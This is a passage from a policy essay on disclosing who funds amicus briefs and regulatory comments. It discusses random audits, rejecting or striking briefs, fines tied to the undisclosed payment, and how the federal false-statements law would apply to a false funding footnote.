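If nobody checks the footnote, its accuracy depends entirely on the filer's honesty. The U.S. Senate bill of 2021 would require Congress's audit office to check compliance every year. Auditing every brief would be expensive, but a random sample would be enough to worry a filer who was thinking of lying. The auditor could request the invoice for each filing, the letters for the grants that paid it and the association's dues schedule. In the worked example, these documents would resolve nearly every doubt.

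A Senate bill on litigation funding, the Litigation Funding Transparency Act of 2026, offers a stricter model. It would require disclosure of the funding agreements themselves in federal class actions and large groups of related cases, according to the Institute for Legal Reform's *Sens. Grassley, Tillis, Kennedy, Cornyn Introduce Litigation Funding Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). It would also bar funders from controlling decisions in those cases. An agreement is better evidence than a summary because it shows what the funder received in return.

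Requiring filers of amicus briefs and comments to publish every grant letter would be excessive, since a letter may describe a charity's unrelated plans. A judge who doubted a funding statement could read the letter in private. An agency would find it harder to keep the letter private, because documents it holds may become public under freedom of information law. An independent auditor could instead inspect the letter at the filer's office and report only whether the statement was accurate.

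### Sanctions

A court's simplest response to a missing funding statement is to refuse the brief. The Supreme Court's Rule 1 lets the Clerk reject any filing that does not comply with the rules. Rejection is too harsh for a forgotten sentence, and letting the filer add it would be fairer. The Court already gives parties 15 days to fix a defective petition for rehearing. The same period would suit a funding statement, unless the judges needed the brief sooner.

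Striking a brief is less useful when a false funding statement is discovered late, because the judges may have read the brief months earlier or already decided the case. Striking also deprives them of an argument that may be sound. The pending version of Rule 29 mentions striking only for briefs that would disqualify a judge, and it sets no penalty for a false funding statement. Courts would have to rely on their general powers, which include disciplining the lawyer who signed the brief.

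An agency has fewer options because it must still consider a significant comment. It can easily display "no funding statement" beside the comment on the docket and let readers draw their own conclusions. If the commenter will not disclose who paid for an estimate and the agency cannot check it, the agency can also give the estimate less weight. But it cannot safely ignore a legal objection because the commenter has not disclosed its funding.

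Fines would avoid this dilemma, since the comment would stay on the record and the filer would still be penalized. An agency generally needs a statute to impose them. The AMICUS Act provides a model. The bill would set a civil fine of up to $200,000 for a knowing violation, "depending on the extent and gravity of the violation", the same maximum as in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Courts could not use the bill to bar anyone from filing, even someone who has broken its rules.

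A single maximum fine of $200,000 could close a small campaign group, while the AI company in the example pays 15 times as much in dues every year. A fine based on the undisclosed payment would be fairer. If the fine were twice the payment, hiding the new member's $150,000 would cost $300,000, and hiding a $2,000 gift would cost $4,000. The law should also let the government fine a funder who arranged the concealment, so that the association doesn't bear the whole risk.

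A federal false-statements statute makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to lie knowingly and wilfully to the government about something material, including in comments. The statute exempts what parties and their lawyers tell a judge in their own case, but an amicus is not a party, so the exemption as worded would not protect a false footnote in an amicus brief.

Prosecutors would have to prove that the filer knew the statement was untrue, and how hard that is depends heavily on how the drafter worded the duty. An association that denies receiving money "intended to fund" a comment can argue about what the donor intended. If it instead denies receiving more than $1,000 that it had requested for the comment, it has much less to argue about, because a single email could prove the denial false. A false answer can be a crime even when answering is voluntary, though declining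 to answer normally is not.
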